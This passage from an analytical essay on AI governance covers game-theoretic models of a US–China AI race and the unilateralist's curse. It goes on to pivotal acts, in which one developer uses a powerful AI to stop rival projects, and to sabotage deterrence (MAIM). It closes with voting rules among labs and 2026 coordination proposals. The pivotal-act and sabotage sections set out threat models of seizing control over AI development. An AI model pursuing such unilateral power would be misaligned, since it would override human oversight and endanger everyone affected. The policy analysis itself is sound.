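Lifland proposes a national version of the conditional pause. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing.

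### When a state gains by stopping alone

Contrary to what critics of such plans often assume, racing is not necessarily a state's better choice for every move its rival might make. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple game. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the result from their formulas.

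In the game, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If the winner's system is safe, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning, so at W = 1 the loser receives nothing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, in which case both states lose C. The researchers base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI experts. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but if it does win, its system is certain to be safe.

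Let s be the chance that a racing winner stays in control, which is 85%. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let σ measure the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost that a state gets from racing against one that pauses. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

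It does better to pause against a racing rival if:

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

These two conditions produce four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table gives the values of C for each, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last column assumes the leading state would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Case | Result | Equal states | One state well ahead |
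|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Two equal states should therefore be willing to pause together once losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But neither gains by pausing while its rival races unless losing control would be almost nine times as bad. A state that is well ahead gains by pausing alone once losing control would be 1.4 times as bad, because it still has a 62% chance of winning after its rival has closed some of the gap. This supports the view that the leader should stop first and undermines the claim that a close race is a reason for the leader to stop.

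A government that took the extinction of its own population seriously might well put the cost higher than nine. If the uncertainty, σ, doubles to 0.2, an equal state gains by pausing alone once C passes only 2.2, because racing gives its rival a less reliable advantage.

A pause in this game is closer to slow, careful development than to the ban that Sanders and Casar want, since a state that pauses can still win. In the game, pausing also makes the winner's system completely safe, which is optimistic if alignment needs decades of work. The game ends when one state builds superintelligence, although in reality the loser might go on to build its own.

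Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know C, and leave differing beliefs for later work. If each state had to estimate C for itself, the curse would return, because one state's underestimate could lead both to race. Suppose that the states are equal and the true C is 3, so that both would do best to pause together. If either state mistakenly estimates that C is below 1.6, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival then does better by racing too.

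Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These show growing concern but are weak evidence about what governments would give up, because a government can set up a safety institute without slowing any of its labs.

### How much trust a joint pause needs

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the game above, this holds for equal states in the Trust case, but only if each expects the other to hold back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

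When the states are equal and C = 3, each state's payoff is 0.50 if both pause and −0.03 if both race. If only one races, its payoff is 0.33 and the pausing state's is −0.19. A state should therefore pause if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will. That threshold rises to 79% if C is 2 and falls to 13% if C is 6, so governments that fear a catastrophe more can accept weaker guarantees from each other.

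Verification could provide some of this confidence. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. If this is right, a state could rely on inspections instead of trusting its rival's intentions. Inspections would help more with a rival that cheats for advantage than with one that honestly believes the danger is small, because the latter might refuse to sign or withdraw openly.

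A state that is behind may be the hardest to persuade. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China. The game suggests that sharing the benefits could be an alternative to threats. When the leader pauses without sharing, the state behind it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to reduce W from 1 to 0.7, the other state would be willing to pause once C passed 2.2.

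## One actor stops everyone else

A state that cannot persuade its rivals to join a pause may consider forcing one on them. If several actors can each halt AI development for everyone, the actor with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it continues. This is spoiling, the reverse of the usual unilateralist's curse, in which the actor with the highest opinion of an action decides whether it happens.

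Suppose five states can each shut down an AI project whose true value is +1. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly judges the project harmful and stops it. An equally valuable step that needs all five to agree has the same chance of being blocked.

| Who decides | Harmful project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) is lost |
|---|---|---|
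| Any one of five can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One actor decides for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can stop it | 0.01% | 58% |

If any one of the five states can stop a project, a harmful project almost never goes ahead, because all five would have to overrate it. But this power also blocks more than half of the good projects.

Suppose a careful state estimates the project's value at −0.3. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, if it were the only judge, it would expect a value of −0.15 and stop the project. But its choice matters only if the other four states would let the project continue. Taking that into account raises its expectation to +0.73, so it should leave the project alone. However, if the others hold back because they fear retaliation or hope that someone else will act, their restraint is weak evidence that the project is safe.

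### Pivotal acts

The most ambitious proposal for stopping everyone else is the pivotal act, in which one developer uses a powerful AI to prevent others from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone.

Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. In his view, if the most powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help either, because someone else will build a stronger one.

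A simple calculation shows why restraint by the leader seems inadequate to Yudkowsky. If each of six developers independently had a 20% chance of building a fatal system, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of them built one. If the leader had no chance of building one, the figure would still be 67%. Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AI to stop the others while few of them have one.

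Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, though he does not advocate it and thinks it would be needlessly difficult. He also argues that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, because anything capable of stopping every other project is dangerous. He spends much of the list explaining why developers are not on course to make such a system safe.

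A pivotal act is meant to end the unilateralist's curse, but it creates another unilateralist situation. Any developer that builds a sufficiently powerful AI must judge how safe its own system is and how dangerous the world would be without the act. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a system that could carry out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense if the alternative is almost certain death. But if a developer believes the risk without the act is 95% when it is really 20%, an act with a 40% risk of catastrophe would double the danger while seeming to cut it by more than half. Among several developers, the first to act is likely to be one that overestimates both the safety of its own system and the danger from everyone else's.

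### Why Critch opposes even the intention

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had argued against such plans two months earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that it probably will if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer should shut the others down by force. He argues that a leading lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. The lab can show these capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology.

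Critch thinks a lab's intention to stop everyone else does harm even if nobody ever acts on it. The lab would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, which would put off potential partners. As the lab grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If the lab obtained a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

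Rivals would also learn of the plan, for example from staff who changed jobs. They would fear an attack and take more risks to get ahead. In the race model described earlier, this raises enmity. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and µ = 1, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

Critch wants humanity to have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers holding that power. He wrote that the successful labs did not seem to endorse pivotal acts, but that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the labs should.

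A commenter on the post replied that these people were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading bodies such as the United Nations, not mistaken in their logic, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events since then partly support Critch. Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities have helped persuade governments to test new models, and the heads of leading labs have called for a slowdown. But no government has yet halted frontier development, so the pessimists have not been proved wrong.

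In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many institutions could bring about the same change together. Several states and companies might each build part of a worldwide system for detecting and shutting down rogue AI, each in its own territory. This would be slower and harder to coordinate, but it would alarm people less and would not change the whole world at once. Unlike a pivotal act, it would also give others a chance to notice a mistake before the system was complete.

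### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also try to stop one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

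Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning and answer critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They therefore have a reason to act before the project succeeds. They also have the means, because frontier data centres are large and hard to hide and most labs have weak security. A state that understands this should not start such a project.

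*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff could arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and sabotage it. Precedents for such sabotage include Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of these was an attack by one nuclear superpower on another, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

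In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia may have even more reason to act, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Delaney puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at 70%. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will act, and if it acts, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that such pressure slows AI development by at least six months.

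MAIM gives every capable state a veto over superintelligence. The unilateralist's curse explains only some of the possible errors, because the states are protecting themselves as well as the common good. If a state fears that a rival will dominate it, better information about the rival's project may confirm the fear. But both states would gain from comparing evidence on whether the rival could lose control of its AI, since neither wants that.

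Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. But anonymity may make mistaken attacks more common. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, fear of being responsible for a bad outcome was one of the few things that made people less willing to impose their choice on a group.

### Thresholds, misreading and escalation

Many critics doubt that states could agree on what would justify sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it, and that MAIM as proposed does not meet these conditions. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack. A state can expand its data centres and training runs gradually,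 without any one step seeming serious enough to justify a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems carrying out AI research with full autonomy would be a suitable red line. They add that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This example is of limited help because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a lab can automate its research gradually and out of sight. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks the final stage could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years.

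A state might also attack because it has misread its rival's progress. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early response from the research organisation RAND. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and he fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Reliability also matters in the model of five states, where doubling the typical error in their estimates from 1 to 2 raises the chance that at least one stops a good project from 58% to 84%.

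Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss red lines, allow inspections and start with mild responses that leave time to negotiate. These measures would reduce errors, but they depend on states leaving their projects visible and vulnerable, and a state that expects sabotage has an obvious reason to hide and protect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

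Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state racing under threat must also spend money and time on protection. They think the threat could steer it towards less risky methods too. This answer is reasonable if the state expects only a modest benefit from winning, but less convincing if it believes its survival is at stake.

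The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the question of who strikes first. In the Cold War, each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by attacking. MAIM instead relies on attacking before the rival has finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents the suicide region model described earlier, expresses the difference in a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its value V exceeds:

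(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and π is the chance of disabling all the enemy's weapons. If I = 1, D = 10 and π = 10%, the threshold is 100. If D rises to 15, the threshold rises to 145, so a more destructive war makes both sides more patient. In the AI race, the corresponding threshold is I/π, where π is the chance that the system is safe, so the damage from a catastrophe does not affect it.

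The threat of sabotage raises this threshold but does not solve the problem. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of disabling the other's project before it is finished, with no further loss to either. A state that puts the chance of safety at 80% would then race once V passed 2.5 instead of 1.25. Even then, a worse catastrophe would not make either state more willing to wait.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also protect their data centres, keep up with each other's progress and prepare society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience rather than restrictions on progress. If these plans worked, fewer actors could stop everyone, which would weaken the reversed curse. But they would do little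 to stop a reckless lab from building a system that nobody could control. Mazarr accepts this partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, but if it came suddenly, the promise would protect the project that most needed to be stopped.

### A country that refuses

An international agreement to halt AI would have to deal with countries that broke it or never joined. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to want a way to detect and prevent violations, and therefore to reject a purely voluntary halt. They propose inspections of data centres, backed by a threat to disable any project that breaks the rules.

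Trade restrictions are a milder option. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear deal in 2015, but they usually delay a determined government rather than stop it, and they work less well against a rich and powerful one. They would be hardest to use against the United States, because it and its allies control much of the world's financial system and chip supply.

In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked what violence Critch expected against countries that would not let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the weapons. He wrote that he had chosen the example of destroying GPUs to be frank about how frightening all such plans are. Another commenter worried that a false alarm might cause a system based in the United States to attack a computer in China or Russia. Spreading the work among many institutions means that no single actor does the planning,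 but someone must still decide when to use force.

That decision can bring back the curse in either form. One member's mistake is enough to cause an attack on an innocent country if any member may act on its own judgement, or to let a violator escape if all members must agree. A member that cheats has at least accepted the rules and the penalty, but a country that never joined may see enforcement as an act of war.

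### Whether a mistaken halt can be undone

Defenders of a halt often argue that wrongly stopping AI is a smaller mistake than wrongly proceeding, because people can restart development later but cannot reverse extinction. The two American models that went offline in June 2026 fit this view, since they returned after 18 days.

The argument is strong when stopping causes only a delay. Suppose good and harmful projects are equally common. Five states that each hold a veto block 42 more of every 100 good projects than a single decision-maker would, and 16 more of every 100 harmful ones. The vetoes are therefore worth having if wrongly proceeding is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly stopping, and extinction is far worse than that compared with losing a year.

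One reply is that delay also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths. If it could prevent half of them, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. The world has just over 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This seems achievable if the risk is large and researchers use the year well. A 50-year halt would have to lower the chance by about 18 percentage points. Counting future generations makes extinction a far greater loss, but it also makes the loss greater if progress never resumes.

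A halt could lead to lasting stagnation, because development can restart only if those who imposed the halt allow it. Suppose five states review a good project every year, and it can go ahead in the first year when none of them objects. If they judged it afresh each time, it would wait about 1.4 years on average. But governments tend to keep their opinions, so one that wrongly considers the project harmful may block it for decades. A developer that carried out a pivotal act could be even harder to overrule, since it would have the only powerful AI. The halt would then change the long-term course of AI development, even if it was meant to be temporary.

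The most serious objection to stopping others by force is that it could start a nuclear war, which, unlike the sabotage of a data centre, cannot be undone. Delaney notes that reasonable people can disagree about whether such a war would be worse than a race to superintelligence, and therefore about whether MAIM is desirable. Suppose a government considers nuclear war a tenth as bad as extinction and thinks that attacking its rival's AI project carries a 10% risk of one. It should attack only if this would lower the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. A government that puts the risk of extinction from AI at 50% could easily believe that it would, while one that puts the whole risk at 1% could not. If several governments can attack, the one with the highest estimate of the risk from AI is the most likely to do so.

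Delaney suggests measures that make sense on either view, including research on making AI safe and on ways to verify an agreement. Better verification would also help a government check its fears about a rival before acting on them.

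## Rules for deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less ready to take or block a step alone, by just enough to remove the curse if everyone in that situation did the same. A government that compares evidence with other governments before acting on its fears is already following part of the principle.

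The principle sets a goal but leaves the method open. When five naive labs consider the harmful release (V = −1), each has a 16% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. To bring the group's chance down to 16%, each lab would have to lower its own to 3.4%. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to meet the goal. The labs can share their evidence and deliberate, adjust their beliefs to account for the disagreement, or keep their beliefs and let the group decide what to do.

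### Sharing evidence

Sharing evidence gives the best results where it is possible. If the five labs averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, they would release the harmful model about 1% of the time and a model that does as much good as the first does harm (V = +1) about 99% of the time.

Sharing evidence and discussing it is often impractical, though, because it takes time and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the danger lies in sharing the evidence. In 1939, for example, Rotblat could not have asked physicists around the world whether to reveal that a chain reaction was possible without revealing it to them. And people who have read the same files and discussed them at length often still disagree about whether to go ahead.

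### Why disagreement survives discussion

Aumann's 1976 theorem shows that two rational people who started with the same beliefs cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They need not exchange their evidence, because each estimate already carries information about the evidence behind it.

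For example, under the assumptions of the earlier example, Lab A measures the value of the release at −2.1 and, after halving this, expects −1.05. Lab E measures +0.3 and expects +0.15. If they tell each other what they expect, each can work out the other's measurement and combine it with its own. Both then expect −0.6, so Lab A becomes less pessimistic and Lab E no longer wants to release the model. If all five labs share their expectations, they all expect −0.78.

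Bostrom and colleagues note that many people doubt whether the theorem applies to real disputes. One problem is that people rarely start with the same beliefs. Suppose Lab E initially believes that releases of this kind are worth about +1, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. After hearing all five measurements, it still expects +0.40, while the other labs expect −0.78, even though no lab has reasoned incorrectly. Enough further evidence would bring their estimates together, but the labs may have to decide before they have it.

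The labs also have to report honestly. If they all want what is best for the world, they have no reason to lie, but a lab that hopes to profit from the release might exaggerate. The other four measurements add up to −5.0, so Lab E could make the average positive by reporting any value above +5.0.

### Deferring without changing one's mind

The third route demands less of people's reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Lab E can keep believing that the release would do good, but it acts on that belief only if the group's rule allows it. Bostrom and colleagues think people with very different moral theories could accept such a rule, some as a moral principle and others as a practical guide.

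The simplest rule is to leave the decision to one member. In a deliberately silly example from the paper, the tallest person able to take the step decides, and everyone else accepts that decision. The group then takes harmful steps no more often than that person would alone. But the rule gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and few people would agree to it.

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains a more plausible version. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would leave one fewer decider. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough, and a company that considers itself the most careful may never find one that qualifies.

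Actors can also defer to laws or customs that discourage people from acting alone, which have the advantage that many people already accept them. However, some of these laws and customs are biased, and national laws are not enough when a step affects the whole world. If every lab obeys the law of its own country, the curse reappears among governments, because the government that thinks most highly of the step is the most likely to permit it.

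Where no suitable law exists, the actors could hold a majority vote and accept the result. A vote limits the effect of one extreme or dishonest estimate. Lab E can overturn an average by claiming a huge benefit, but it would still lose a vote four to one.

Actors who cannot communicate could each imagine the vote instead, and go ahead only if they expect a majority in favour. Bostrom and colleagues expect this to help somewhat even if people predict one another's views badly, provided that the most optimistic actors realise how optimistic they are. The rule can fail if they don't. In the worked example, a lab that knows only its own measurement of +0.3 should think there is about a 69% chance that at least two of the other four would vote with it, so it would expect to win and release the model. Lab E therefore needs evidence about the others, such as their public statements, or the fact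 that they have had the same model for months without releasing it.

### Comparing the rules

The case for voting draws on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five voters is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

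The five labs are right 84% of the time about steps worth +1 or −1, so voting should suit them well.

| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) taken | Good step (V = +1) taken |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| One designated lab decides | 16% | 84% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| The labs act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

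A majority vote beats a single decider in both columns, so it is the better rule however one weighs the two kinds of mistake. The choice between a majority and unanimity is harder, because unanimity blocks almost every harmful release but also more than half of the good ones. Averaging does slightly better than a majority vote because a vote ignores the size of each estimate, so Lab A's −2.1 and Lab D's −0.6 each count as one vote against.

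Voting helps less when labs make the same mistakes. If the five labs share a single judgement half the time, they take the harmful step 9% of the time under majority rule, instead of 3%, and still take it 8% of the time under unanimity. A stricter rule would then block many good steps and add very little safety.

Outvoted labs must also accept the result. If one lab ignores the vote and releases the model whenever its own estimate is positive, the risk under majority rule rises from 3% to 17%. With two such labs, the risk is 30%, about the same as if they were the only labs and each acted on its own estimate.

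### When one mistake is much worse than the other

A simple majority may not be enough if a harmful release would do far more damage than a missed opportunity. Suppose that good and harmful releases are equally common, and that the most damaging ones are no easier to recognise than the rest. When the labs vote three to two in favour of a release, the odds that it is good are 5.3 to 1. The group should go ahead on such a vote only if a harmful release is less than 5.3 times as bad as missing a good one.

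With four votes in favour the odds are 149 to 1, and with five they are about 4,200 to 1. Requiring four votes is therefore best when a harmful release is between 5.3 and 149 times as bad, and requiring all five is best between 149 and about 4,200. Above that, even a unanimous vote would not justify release. A release that might cause a global catastrophe could easily exceed that threshold, and the labs would then need better evidence before any vote could justify it.

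In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) also argues for a higher threshold when the stakes are unequal, but he starts from conflicting interests. He studied the spraying of reflective particles to cool the planet, which might cost about $8 billion a year, so a single country with a medium-sized economy could do it. Efforts to cut emissions face the problem of free riders, who want others to pay. Spraying is so cheap that it has the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls the free driver. Without rules, the country that wants the most cooling decides the temperature for everyone.

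In Weitzman's model, each citizen has a preferred level of spraying. Every unit above that level costs the citizen λ, and every unit below it costs 1 − λ. If too much spraying is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4. A small increase costs λ for each citizen who already has enough, and saves 1 − λ for each who wants more. If a share S of citizens want more, the increase does more good than harm when:

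(1 − λ)S > λ(1 − S)

This simplifies to S > λ. An increase should therefore need the support of three quarters of the voters and, by the same reasoning, a decrease should need only one quarter. Weitzman proves that the level of spraying that survives every such vote also has the lowest total loss.

For example, five countries of equal size might want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of spraying. Without rules, the country that wants 10 units sprays that amount, and the total loss, counting one citizen per country, is 25.5. A simple majority would settle on 2 units, with a loss of 4.5. Weitzman's rule would lead to 1 unit, with a loss of 3.75.

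The five labs should use a simple majority when a harmful release is three times as bad as a missed good one, even though a three-quarters rule would require four of their five votes. The countries need a different threshold because they disagree for a different reason. Spraying affects each country differently, so a country that votes against it is trying to avoid a real loss. A lab that votes against a release may have misjudged it, since the labs all want the same outcome. Disputes about AI involve both conflicting interests and honest errors, so a voting rule for AI would have to allow for both.

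Weitzman calls the proposal naive, because few international votes are binding, and calls the three-quarters threshold somewhat arbitrary. His one reason for hope is that countries would not have to divide up a heavy cost of compliance, as they do when they cut emissions. AI labs lack this advantage, since a lab that forgoes a release loses revenue. Weitzman's rule also lets a quarter of the voters reduce the spraying later. Under an equivalent rule, voters could withdraw a model that runs on its developer's servers, but they could not recall open weights.

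### Precedents in biology

Biologists have twice set up procedures of this kind. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the work.

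This joint pause worked without a vote or a legal penalty. It lasted less than a year, and the scientists knew a meeting would follow. They also lost months of research, much less than a leading AI company would lose by stopping. The conference needed only broad agreement to restart the work. If it had required every participant's consent, the most worried scientist could have blocked the research indefinitely.

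The second case is an agreement in the early 2000s among a group of scientific journals to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice about them. It followed two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think the agreement may have helped lift the curse. But it covered only the journals that joined it, so a rejected author could try another journal or post the paper online, and the horsepox synthesis was still published years later.

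### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

AI labs faced a similar decision about publication in 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and that increasingly dire speculation followed.

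Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The December decision follows the principle of conformity quite closely. Two rival labs and a government compared their views before revealing anything, and the labs then announced that they were holding back. If a third lab finds the same weaknesses, it will know that two others chose not to publish, whereas the physicists of 1939 could only guess why their colleagues were silent.

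The two companies can control what they publish, who on their staff sees the findings, and how much their models will help people develop such attacks. They can also protect their own systems, which they plan to move to newer standards by the first half of 2027. But the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so anyone with a sufficiently capable model might find them. Two labs found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. The companies acknowledge this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

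That third party could publish the weaknesses, report them to its own government, sell them or quietly use them. The two earlier refusals would be a strong reason not to publish if it wanted to serve the common good, but they would not deter a criminal or a hostile intelligence agency. The statement may even help such an attacker slightly, because it confirms that weaknesses exist and says that the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them. The attacker would then know to look at older standards.

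The companies presumably accepted this risk because few organisations would hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why. Withholding the details gives everyone else more time to switch, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they do it. Either company could also change its mind and publish, since the statement mentions no penalty for doing so.

### Who could still act alone in AI

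The arrangement between Anthropic and OpenAI covers only one set of findings. No similar procedure yet governs the training and release of frontier models in general, though several proposals would move toward one.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the first signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter sets no rule, so every lab is as free to act alone as before. It may still help with the first two routes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that labs may need ways to coordinate. Employees who were privately worried can now see that their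 counterparts at rival labs are worried too, and they know those counterparts can see the same.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can report a dangerous decision, but the proposal gives them no vote on it, so Anthropic could still act alone. The second step would not cover Chinese companies, and the third would not cover any country that refused to sign.

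Under competition law, rival labs that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Two of the rules that Bostrom and colleagues suggest conflict here, because a lab that defers to existing law may be unable to hold a vote with its competitors. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

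Amodei's November essay discusses legislation that would let the government block a training run inside a company as well as a public release, as Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. An agency would stop models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. This precaution is sensible because an agency with such powers could block good projects as well as harmful ones.

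Such an agency would reduce the curse more if it covered more labs. Suppose that three of the five labs are American and need its approval, and that the agency judges as well as a lab does and makes errors independently of the labs. Its veto would cut the chance that one of the three releases the harmful model from 40% to 6%. But the two foreign labs would remain free to act, so the total risk would fall only from 58% to 34%. For a related reason, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would probably require international coordination.

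The proposed law would also make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh notes that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A lab that chooses its own waiting period can also shorten it without anyone else's approval.

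Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's. According to Parekh, they call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. But they don't say who would enforce the limits, so a lab that believed its safeguards were good enough could go ahead. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

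The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement among six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures may improve each company's judgement. If they halved every lab's typical error, the chance that at least one of five labs released the harmful model would fall from 58% to about 11%, even though each could still act alone. Audits that only check whether a company followed its own procedures would help much less.

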